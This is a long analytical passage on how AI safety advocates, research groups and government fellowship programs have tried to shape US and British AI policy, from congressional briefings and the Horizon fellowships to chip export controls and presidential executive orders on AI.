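People who want AI safety laws have found it fairly easy to get meetings with lawmakers and their staff, and several have written about how those meetings went. Their accounts are the closest thing to a test of Klein's advice as applied to AI. They are good evidence of how people do this work but not of whether it changes policy, because most of the writers hoped to attract donors or recruits, and people whose meetings went badly have less reason to write about them. The accounts also leave out the staffers' opinions.

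### Getting the meeting

Akash Wasil ("Orpheus" in Orpheus and hath) had little policy experience when he went to Washington for the Center for AI Safety in May 2023. The trip was his own idea. He first consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance and found that very few people in the field had spoken to a congressional staffer. Several of those he consulted encouraged him, but one prominent specialist told him not to go. He then sent cold emails, including a short mass email to staffers who covered technology, and was impressed by how many replied. He met staffers in their offices or on Zoom.

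Most staffers wanted someone to explain the basics, such as what a large language model is. Wasil had expected them to dismiss human extinction as science fiction, but many found the danger plausible, though they had no plans to work on it. About 10% of the offices were thinking of introducing a bill or playing a major part in someone else's. Staffers introduced him to two members of Congress. He thought most of the trip's value came from finding allies, including about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help move a bill. He found about one such staffer for every 12 to 18 meetings, so even if Klein is right that only a few people matter, a newcomer may have to meet dozens of others to find them.

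Leticia García Martínez had a similar experience in Britain, where she works for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities). She reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that cold emails worked better than expected and that nobody got angry about repeated reminders. Few of the politicians knew much about AI. One staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!"

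Wasil and García Martínez both learned to bring a specific request. Wasil wished he had carried a one-page summary from the start, and a British politician interrupted García Martínez to ask what a lawmaker could do about the problem. They also learned to discount compliments, because staffers and politicians are polite to almost everyone. They paid more attention to people who introduced them to colleagues or asked for help with a proposal.

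### Polite staffers and powerful committees

A critic who tried to work on AI policy in Washington in 2018 told Wasil that many staffers are skilled at pretending to listen, and that part of their job is to make interest groups feel heard. The critic thought Wasil had done well to find a few useful people among them. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, admits that even unwelcome groups can often get a meeting or two with a junior staffer.

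Most of the people Wasil met also worked in members' own offices rather than for committees, and he agreed that committees were extremely important to anyone promoting a specific bill. His meetings therefore mostly show access to members' offices, which is the easiest kind to get.

Booth was a fellow advising Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee. She points out a gap in the older laws that already apply to AI. Banks and other lenders often rent AI models from technology companies, and five of the seven federal financial regulators can examine such suppliers. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees much of the mortgage market, is one of the two that cannot. Booth wants Congress to give it that power.

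This is much more modest than the licensing system for advanced AI that Wasil was discussing with staffers, but it falls within one committee's jurisdiction and might need only a short amendment. An outsider visiting a different office every hour would probably never notice the gap. Booth does not claim that Congress adopted any of her ideas. She also had less reason than the others to exaggerate, because she had already left for a university job and was not asking for donations.

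### Counting researchers and advocates

In a 2025 series called *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe argued that too many AI governance specialists write papers and too few talk to officials. He estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers in the field and 55.75 full-time advocates.

He got these figures from organizations' websites and LinkedIn. He counted people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and those in government relations, communications or outreach as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out government employees, most professors and students, technical safety researchers, and anyone who seemed to oppose all AI regulation. He did not publish the list of names because some groups prefer to keep a low profile, so outsiders would have to redo the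 count to check it.

The ratio depends heavily on what researchers do all day, as these rough recalculations show:

| Assumption | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 3.6 |
| Add his own ten staff, whom he left out, as advocates | 3.1 |
| Add 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research group he left out, as researchers | 4.0 |
| Researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy and are half as good at it | 2.8 |
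| Researchers spend 30% of their time on advocacy and are equally good at it | 1.2 |

Green-Lowe thought advocates should outnumber researchers because research on AI policy is useful only if someone persuades officials to act on it. He compared the field to a building site with one carpenter and five surveyors, where even a brilliant sixth surveyor would add less than a second carpenter who was still learning. He also estimated that a typical staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year for any one AI proposal, which is too little to understand an academic paper.

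He is probably right that a paper nobody explains to Congress will seldom change a law. But the ratio does not show what the next person should do, since 60 advocates can all use the same good study. The two jobs also overlap. Ashton Carter would probably have counted as a researcher in 1991, even though he worked on the Nunn-Lugar bill.

One reader objected that inventing safer AI might be more promising than trying to out-lobby an industry that would soon be raising hundreds of billions of dollars. Green-Lowe replied that he was comparing advocacy only with policy research, and the reader then agreed. By Green-Lowe's count, four technology companies had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, more than all the researchers and advocates on his list combined, though many of those lobbyists must work on subjects other than AI.

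Another reader said that AI safety advocates had worked so closely with the Biden administration that they turned Republicans against their ideas. If so, more advocacy of the same kind could do harm. Green-Lowe thought Republican opposition was weaker than the reader suggested, but he agreed about the risk and said advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties.

In an earlier discussion of Wasil's trip, a reader described someone who was gaining influence in government but quit because AI governance researchers had nothing specific to ask for. Wasil thought most proposals were still far from usable as the text of a bill. The worst shortage may therefore have been of people who could draft legislation. Green-Lowe also wanted more researchers to do this work.

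### The end of the Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy in June 2023. By January 2025 it had ten staff, including three with at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill. Its main proposal was a bill that would require independent audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a system's release if the audit was inadequate.

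In less than two years the group held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Green-Lowe says three offices accepted its edits to their AI bills, but he would not name them because that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot check his claim. None of those bills passed. Several offices also invited the group to suggest AI measures for the annual defense and spending bills, and it submitted 15. Green-Lowe says it was the only organization listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to help stop terrorists from ordering dangerous DNA by mail. This suggests that even a small group can find useful work that nobody else is doing.

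In 2024 Green-Lowe needed about 80 hours to find each new employee and about one hour to raise the money for that person's salary. Then the Center for AI Policy's funding fell by more than half. By May 2025 the group had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. Open Philanthropy, then a leading funder of AI safety work, and several other funders turned it down. Green-Lowe appealed to the public for donations, but Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the group soon closed for lack of money, while Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws. The group's *AI Policy Weekly #77* says that in its last normal week, its staff finished an estimate of what its model bill would cost.

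Green-Lowe thought funders undervalued advocacy because so many of them came from academic research. A former employee later blamed the group itself more, because it had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lost two members of its founding team. When asked to judge the group's impact, the employee wrote that nobody really knew. That answer is more believable than the fundraising appeal, partly because the employee still wanted donors to fund a successor and so had a reason to claim more impact.

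Green-Lowe believed that advocates had wasted a policy window in spring 2023 because they had neither a concrete proposal nor contacts in Congress. Wasil's experience supports at least the first reason, since staffers kept asking him for a draft bill that he didn't have. The Center for AI Policy wrote a draft bill for Congress to use after a disaster, but a group with that plan has to keep operating until the disaster happens. The Center lasted two years. If a window has a 15% chance of opening each year, as in the earlier example, there is a 52% chance that none will open even in four years.

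### Signatures in Britain

ControlAI asks British politicians to sign a public statement, which makes its results easier to check. The statement cites experts' warnings about extinction and asks the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. By May 2025, about a third of the politicians briefed by García Martínez had signed.

García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 to 50 had signed, they began to introduce colleagues and the campaign spread more easily. By February 2026 it had over 100 supporters. García Martínez partly credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualized deepfakes and the speed of AI progress.

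In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author report that the total reached 125 signatures by May 5, 2026. They say about 48.5% of politicians who had not signed before their meeting did so afterward. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so more than 40 politicians probably signed without a briefing. This fits García Martínez's description of support spreading between colleagues. It also suggests that some who signed after a briefing might have signed anyway.

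The same assessment calls ControlAI's campaign one of the fastest in recent British politics. Its writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. Their figures for members of the House of Commons alone are less flattering. ControlAI had signed up about 46 in 16 months, while a campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union signed up 87 in about 12. However, the referendum campaign had a wealthy chairman and a popular cause, while ControlAI started with no contacts and had only about three people briefing politicians.

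British politicians were also much easier to meet than members of Congress. The politician attended all but 14 of García Martínez's 140 first briefings, while Wasil met only two members of Congress. Members of Parliament have very few staff, and most members have little control over what becomes law, because the government decides which bills get most of Parliament's time. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters in a period when ControlAI had about one meeting with ministers. ControlAI's supporters proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down AI systems in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not yet considered it in early May 2026.

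### Whether to mention extinction

The accounts disagree most about how frank to be. Wasil usually listed loss of control over AI among other dangers and rarely made it his main point, though he later wished he had emphasized it more. Early on, staffers and members of Parliament wrongly told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

García Martínez begins by showing politicians a one-sentence statement from 2023, rather than simply asserting that AI could kill everyone. In it, leading scientists and the heads of the largest AI companies said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Politicians often react to the names. Wasil helped write the statement before he went to Washington, and he thought it had done over 100 times more good than many other things he did. This is some evidence against Klein's claim about presence,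 since a specialist can write one sentence anywhere.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that opening with extinction puts many people off. It cites a five-country survey in which the share of people worried about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as campaigners talked more about extinction. Many other things changed in those years. The essay accepts that ControlAI's approach worked on members of Parliament, but a politician who has 45 minutes to ask questions may react differently from someone who sees an advertisement.

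Asking Congress to ban superintelligence may be harder than warning it about the danger. Green-Lowe found that any talk of a ban or pause brought "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while staffers listened with interest to proposals for mandatory audits. ControlAI now asks American lawmakers for such a ban, and says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. That count includes everyone briefed, whether or not they agreed, so it doesn't show how much support a ban has. The British signatures don't show this either, because the statement asked for regulation rather than a ban. AI has become much more capable since Green-Lowe's meetings, so staffers may now take the idea more seriously.

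By 2026 some members of Congress were raising fears about existential risk themselves. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Min, describes a House subcommittee discussion that April in which the conversation turned to existential risks. But one member also worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about fake pornography, and a third about AI systems that might refuse to help the military kill. A specialist who had read about those concerns before meeting one of these members could start with the one that member had raised and still be honest about extinction later in the meeting.

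## Fellowships that place technical experts in government

A fellow works inside a congressional office instead of visiting it, as Akash Wasil and the other advocates did, and sometimes works on the bills that advocates want to influence. A fellowship may therefore be the easiest way for an engineer to follow Klein's advice. The field experiments also suggest that fellows could be persuasive, since legislators responded to a caucus's own intern but not to an advocate with the same information. But an outside organization often pays the fellow's salary, and critics say this lets donors influence policy through people who look like ordinary staff.

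### From application to placement

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that mostly places experts in AI and biotechnology, grew out of a hiring problem that its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, faced in 2019 while helping to recruit staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Many people understood the technology but had never worked in policy, so hiring them was risky, as he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

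Horizon's process takes almost a year. People who wanted to start in 2027 had to apply by August 30, 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Applicants answer written questions, do interviews, provide references, and complete a short paid work test. They must know a technology well but don't need policy experience. From January to March, the new fellows train part-time and remotely, learning how the government works and how to write a policy memo. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy.

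In April and May, Horizon fellows decide which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them to the offices and helps them prepare for interviews, but each one chooses whether to take a fellow. Nearly all fellows find a place, and most get several offers. They usually start in the summer. The office then directs their work while Horizon pays them.

Someone who applied after an AI disaster would probably arrive too late to help with the first response. Horizon now also has an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible.

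Most fellows starting in 2027 will earn $130,000 a year, plus $17,000 toward benefits. Junior fellows will earn $78,000 and can work only at think tanks. A new senior level pays at least $190,000, more than most members of Congress earn and about as much as senior civil servants can earn. In 2023, when the standard salary was $105,000, Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he did not want to attract people who would later refuse a government salary, which is harder to avoid with the higher pay.

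A fellow's duties depend on the office. TechCongress (2026), a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, says its fellows help write letters and memos, do research, and prepare for hearings. Fellows may also help draft bills. Under House ethics guidance, offices should not give fellows work that would benefit the sponsoring organization, other than by broadening the fellow's own knowledge. This guidance is hard to apply when the sponsor's donors care about a whole subject, such as AI.

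### Three programs

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the oldest of the three main fellowship programs. The program started in 1973 with seven fellows in Congress and now places most of its fellows in federal agencies. Applicants need a doctorate, or a master's degree in engineering plus three years of work experience. Scientific societies pay for many of the fellows in Congress, and agencies generally pay for the ones they host. No single donor can control a program with so many funders, but an agency can stop taking fellows when its budget shrinks.

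| Program | First fellows | Fellows so far | Main funders | Where fellows work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS | 1973 | About 4,000 | Scientific societies and host agencies | Mostly agencies, also Congress |
| TechCongress | 2016 | Over 130 | Foundations | Congress |
| Horizon | 2022 | Over 80, plus 35 due to start in 2026 | Private donors | Congress, agencies and think tanks |

The figures for the Horizon Institute for Public Service come from a job notice it published in early 2026. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for that year. TechCongress divides its fellows equally between Democratic and Republican offices.

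The programs measure success differently. Horizon says more than 90% of its former fellows moved into full-time jobs in policy or government. TechCongress says 35 of its fellows, about a quarter, became congressional staffers. The TechCongress figure leaves out fellows who went to agencies or think tanks, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Both programs also choose people who want to work in policy, and some of them would have found policy jobs without a fellowship.

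### The Politico investigation

In 2023 Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were helping Chuck Schumer prepare AI legislation. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to get a license before developing advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former Horizon fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

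Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many effective altruists worry that AI could wipe out humanity.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that this worry would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. She also thought licensing would help OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could meet the requirements. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

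Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a stake. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows. He compared the program to a pro-Israel lobbying group paying for foreign policy staff through a seemingly independent foundation.

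Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not pursue policy goals, send fellows to particular offices, or screen them for their beliefs about AI risk. He did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Levine also argued that strict rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into his philanthropy.

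The financial charge is weaker, because Moskovitz had promised to give the profits away and an Anthropic co-founder had publicly opposed licensing. Raji's complaint about priorities is harder to dismiss, because a donor who wants Congress to take extinction seriously may only need to pay for fellows who already worry about it, without giving them instructions. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also that the program valued ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer had this language when Politico investigated.

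The offices mostly said that their fellows worked under supervision and that the senators made their own decisions. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired that person. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not respond.

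Politico showed that the fellows had excellent access. At least two attended a closed meeting between senators and technology executives. But the article did not trace any part of a bill to a fellow, and Congress did not pass the licensing plan. The article's clearest example of an attempt to change policy came from Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded. He said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, which any outsider could have done.

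Like Horizon, AAAS took money from funders with a stake in AI policy. Later in 2023 it emerged that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six AI fellows AAAS had placed in the Senate. Those companies had a much more direct financial interest in AI law than Moskovitz did.

### Export controls

By 2025 conservatives were criticizing Horizon too, this time over limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) pointed out that many effective altruists support such limits. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government.

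Republican Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Even if the fellow wrote much of it, Banks may have wanted such a bill already, since many Republicans who worry about China favor export controls. The Senate added the act to its version of the annual defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law.

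Horizon repeated that it takes no policy positions and that host offices decide what fellows do. Someone close to the organization said some fellows were skeptical of export controls and effective altruism. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which suggests Horizon was not simply serving one party.

In 2023, critics thought Horizon's fellows would help the leading AI companies, but in 2025 critics linked the fellows to a policy that would reduce Nvidia's sales. Both groups suspected that the fellows were advancing their donors' beliefs. Researchers could test this by comparing host offices' positions before and after the fellows arrived.

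### Who pays

A fellow can speak frankly to a member of Congress because the office believes the fellow works for the member. If colleagues start to suspect that the fellow serves a donor, they may leave the fellow out of the conversations that made the job worth having. They could reasonably suspect this if one donor provides most of the money, or if they can't find out who the donors are.

Horizon was legally separate from its first funder but still relied heavily on the same couple, Moskovitz and Tuna. Zwetsloot said in November 2023 that Horizon had to raise money from a wide range of sources, and it had already found some other donors. But the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, gave it $11.8 million that year, according to the Washington Examiner. That was more than four times what Horizon had spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

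The largest grants to Horizon in 2024 came through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose holders recommend where the money goes. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Granted AI's *Horizon Institute For Public Service* puts Horizon's annual revenue at $13.1 million. If the figures are for the same year, those two grants made up more than four-fifths of it. Tax filings name the institutions managing these accounts but not the donors behind particular grants, so a chief of staff who wanted to know who was ultimately paying for a fellow would have to ask Horizon.

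Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. This rule would exclude a chip company that asked that a fellow oppose export controls, but not a donor who wanted the same thing without saying so. Publishing each large donor's name and contribution would do more to reassure offices.

### Political attacks and new partners

Horizon's connection to effective altruism became a bigger liability in 2026. Trump administration officials attacked the movement by name that September, and the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe these attacks as a way to discredit wider fears about AI before those fears lead to laws. A Republican office might now hesitate to take a fellow with any link to the movement, even if the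 fellow disagrees with it.

Horizon has also worked with conservatives. In August 2026 it scheduled a three-day workshop in Washington with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, for people considering careers in AI policy. The topics included export controls, jobs, free speech and child protection. The previous year's workshop had 42 participants, according to Harvard University's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop*. Some of them now work at or are affiliated with the White House science office, the government's AI testing center and the conservative Heritage Foundation. The workshop probably did not get them those positions, but a conservative partner may make Horizon's fellows easier for Republicans to trust.

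Horizon now helps some people enter the field more gradually. Its Career Accelerator, which runs online from September to May, is partly for researchers who want to do policy projects alongside their own work, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026). The program is useful for people who aren't ready to move, but it doesn't give them the daily contact with an office that makes the full fellowship valuable.

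Congress could avoid much of the dispute over donors by paying for its own experts. In October 2026 Representative Nate Moran, a Republican, was recruiting a fellow to work only on AI. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is …* that no House member seemed to have anyone on their personal staff who worked only on AI. If Moran's office pays the fellow's salary, nobody can accuse an outside donor of buying influence through the job. But office budgets are limited, so members who want free help will probably keep taking fellows funded by outside donors.

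### Whether fellows change policy

Some fellows have clearly done useful work. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that one helped run the health department's program for free COVID tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. That fellow plausibly made a difference, but by helping to carry out a policy that officials had already chosen.

The evidence that fellows influence legislation is weaker. TechCongress describes one fellow who worked on algorithmic accountability for Senator Ron Wyden and another who worked on data privacy for Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Congress did not pass either office's main bill on its topic before the next elections. The fellows may have improved the drafts, but their offices were already interested in these issues. As in Hall and Deardorff's theory, they may have helped allies do more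 without changing anyone's mind.

Fellows may also have effects that don't appear in any bill. For example, a fellow who warns a senator that a definition is unworkable may stop a bad amendment before anyone outside the office sees it. Staff are unlikely to credit a fellow publicly, because members want credit for their own laws. Researchers who looked only for fellows' names in the public record would miss much of their influence.

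Because most Horizon fellows get several offers, some offices each year want a fellow and don't get one. Researchers could compare the AI bills, amendments and hearing questions from these offices with those from the offices fellows chose. Fellows probably prefer offices that are already active on AI, so the comparison would have to account for what each office did beforehand. One year's placements would be too few, but the three programs could pool several years of records.

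## Expert influence on executive action on AI since 2022

A fellow in a government office still has to persuade someone else to act. But President Biden's team hired several of the researchers who had called for limits on selling chips to China and had them write the policy. Their work is the clearest recent case of a small group of experts changing AI policy, though much of what happened afterward shows how easily a president can undo such a change.

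### The chip controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, required licenses for selling the most powerful AI chips to China and said it would normally refuse them. It also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* describes the rules as the broadest export control measure in decades. The rules also applied to foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States control goods made abroad with American technology.

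Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had been working on the subject since it opened in 2019. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* says Open Philanthropy provided almost all of its money, with a $55 million grant before it opened and another $42 million in 2021. Under CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, the researchers Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan helped write reports that called for America and its allies to tighten control over chips and chipmaking equipment. In January 2021, the month Biden took office, Khan published *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, which discussed how China's dependence on foreign chips benefited American security. A commission on AI that Congress had set up, where Chris McGuire led research, also recommended export controls that year.

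All five men had joined the administration by the end of 2021. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that they were told to start work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition. They later extended the plan to AI chips. Several officials credited Chhabra with getting the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022.

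Few cases have a better documented link between experts and policy, since the same people published the idea and then helped turn it into a regulation. But the first Trump administration had already used the foreign direct product rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, backed the controls, and Biden wanted to compete aggressively with China. His team may have hired these experts because it already wanted what they recommended. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 made officials more eager to act fast. Biden would probably have approved some new controls without CSET, but perhaps later and with weaker limits on AI chips.

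The preparation for controls on China also helped the government respond to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to two people who spoke to The Wire China, Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the government would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. Two months later, after the invasion, the government applied the foreign direct product rule to Russia. Kingdon's theory would predict something like this, where a solution is applied to a problem its designers did not have in mind.

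The chip controls are a much better example of CSET's influence than the speech Klein cited, and they fit all four of his claims fairly well. But CSET had far more money than most small groups, and its researchers had their greatest effect after they took government jobs.

### Nvidia and the equipment makers

The companies that lost sales also had plenty of access. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, which make chipmaking machines, hired a well-connected lobbying firm and wrote to Congress and the agencies. They cooperated enough to convince many officials that narrow rules would work. One person familiar with those talks thought this had let the companies keep doing a great deal of business in China.

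Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, did worse under Biden. A former Commerce official said the company had wanted no limit on the chips it could sell to China, and might have influenced where the limit was set if it had been more flexible. Five people said Nvidia's representatives had privately dismissed supporters of the controls as dumb or uninformed. In 2023 Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip about as good as the A800, which the company had designed to comply with the first rules. Three other agencies and the White House rejected the proposal, and the October 2023 update to the rules banned sales of the A800 to China.

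After President Trump returned to office, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could appeal directly to him, and Trump could overrule everyone else. In August 2025 the administration reversed its own ban on selling China the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in return for 15% of the revenue. Trump called the H20 "obsolete", a description two analysts recognized from Nvidia's private arguments. The similarity alone is weak evidence that Huang persuaded him, and Trump also wanted a trade deal with China, but Huang did get the decision he wanted.

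By then the government had lost many of the people who might have argued against him. In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, the senior technology official on the National Security Council, after meeting with the activist Laura Loomer. The administration later closed Feith's office, which had done much to design the controls under Biden. BIS lost at least 30% of its export policy and licensing staff. Experts who had relied on trusted friends in those offices had little influence through them after they left.

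### The 2023 executive order

Biden signed his main order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. Its strictest provision made companies tell the government when they were training very large models and share the results of safety tests.

That December, Politico reported, partly from a recording of an internal meeting, that the RAND Corporation had helped draft the order, including the reporting requirements. Matheny was RAND's chief executive by then. He had worked in the Biden White House with Jeff Alstott, the RAND researcher who had circulated a licensing proposal in Congress. In April and May 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million for research on AI and biosecurity, to spend at Matheny's discretion. Matheny also became a trustee of a body that oversees Anthropic. RAND said the grants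 had no effect on its recommendations and that Matheny had no financial interest in Anthropic.

If Politico's account is right, RAND influenced the executive order, but its experts did not get everything they wanted. Matheny and Alstott had both supported licenses for advanced AI, while the order required only reports. A president could hardly have created a licensing system without Congress. The largest AI companies had also promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models and share information about risks, so officials had a reason to ask for reports even without RAND's advice.

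Experts who disagreed with RAND influenced the order too. Much of the order dealt with discrimination, workers' rights and the government's own use of AI. It cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had helped write. He thought Open Philanthropy's warnings about catastrophe bordered on fearmongering.

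Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The order's reporting requirement ended, and the officials who had worked with RAND on the order left with Biden. But Commerce kept the AI Safety Institute, which it had set up just after the order. In June 2025 it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and companies continued to let CAISI test their models.

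### The AI Action Plan

Three days after the repeal, Trump gave officials 180 days to write a new plan, as PolicyRisk's *U.S. Ditches AI Rules to Stay Ahead in Tech Race* (2025) notes. The White House asked the public for suggestions in February and received more than 10,000 comments. It published the AI Action Plan in July 2025.

Three officials signed the plan: Secretary of State Marco Rubio, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had helped fund the Fairshake super PAC. Dean Ball, one of the plan's main writers, had been publishing a newsletter on AI policy before he joined the White House in April. He left in August.

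The plan mostly favored faster AI development. It called for removing regulations and for considering states' AI laws when awarding federal money. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it also supported research on how AI models work internally, tests of their abilities, and protection against biological threats. AI safety specialists had recommended all three. But with 10,000 comments, almost anything in the plan would match something somebody had asked for, so a match does not show that a comment had any effect. Early drafts, or notes from the people who wrote them, would be much better evidence.

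Those who wrote the plan did not control what Trump did next. The plan recommended keeping the chip controls and adding new ones on parts for chipmaking machines. But the H20 deal came the following month, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200.

### The order Trump put off

The administration took more interest in safety after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking abilities. Mondaq attributes the change to Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order under which companies would voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Both were already limiting access to their best hacking models, so a wait may have been less of a burden for them than for their rivals.

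On May 21 Trump called off the signing while technology executives were on their way to the ceremony. Sacks had spoken with him since the previous evening, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies were developing advanced models, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks had left his White House post in March but still attended official briefings on the order that week. He reportedly indicated that he would not oppose the order. He then told Trump that voluntary testing could turn into a licensing system, and that a later president could make the testing mandatory.

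The opponents also found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly denied pressing for the delay. One of Axios's sources said Trump "just hates regulation", so he may have needed little persuading.

Even so, this is better evidence of influence than most of the evidence for AI safety specialists, because the order was ready to sign and the president changed his mind within hours of the calls. It supports Klein's claim about trust, though the trusted people were investors and executives. It gives little support to his claim about presence, since phone calls were enough.

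The opponents' victory ended 12 days later, when Trump signed a revised version on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable differences from the May draft. The government would get models up to 30 days early instead of 90, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and officials would also have to consult the commerce secretary. Opponents had therefore shortened the maximum testing time but had not stopped the order.

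Trump also faced pressure to regulate AI more strictly. More than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter in May urging him to require government approval of powerful models. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, found that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. Neither the letter nor the poll is known to have changed his mind.

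### Who tests the models

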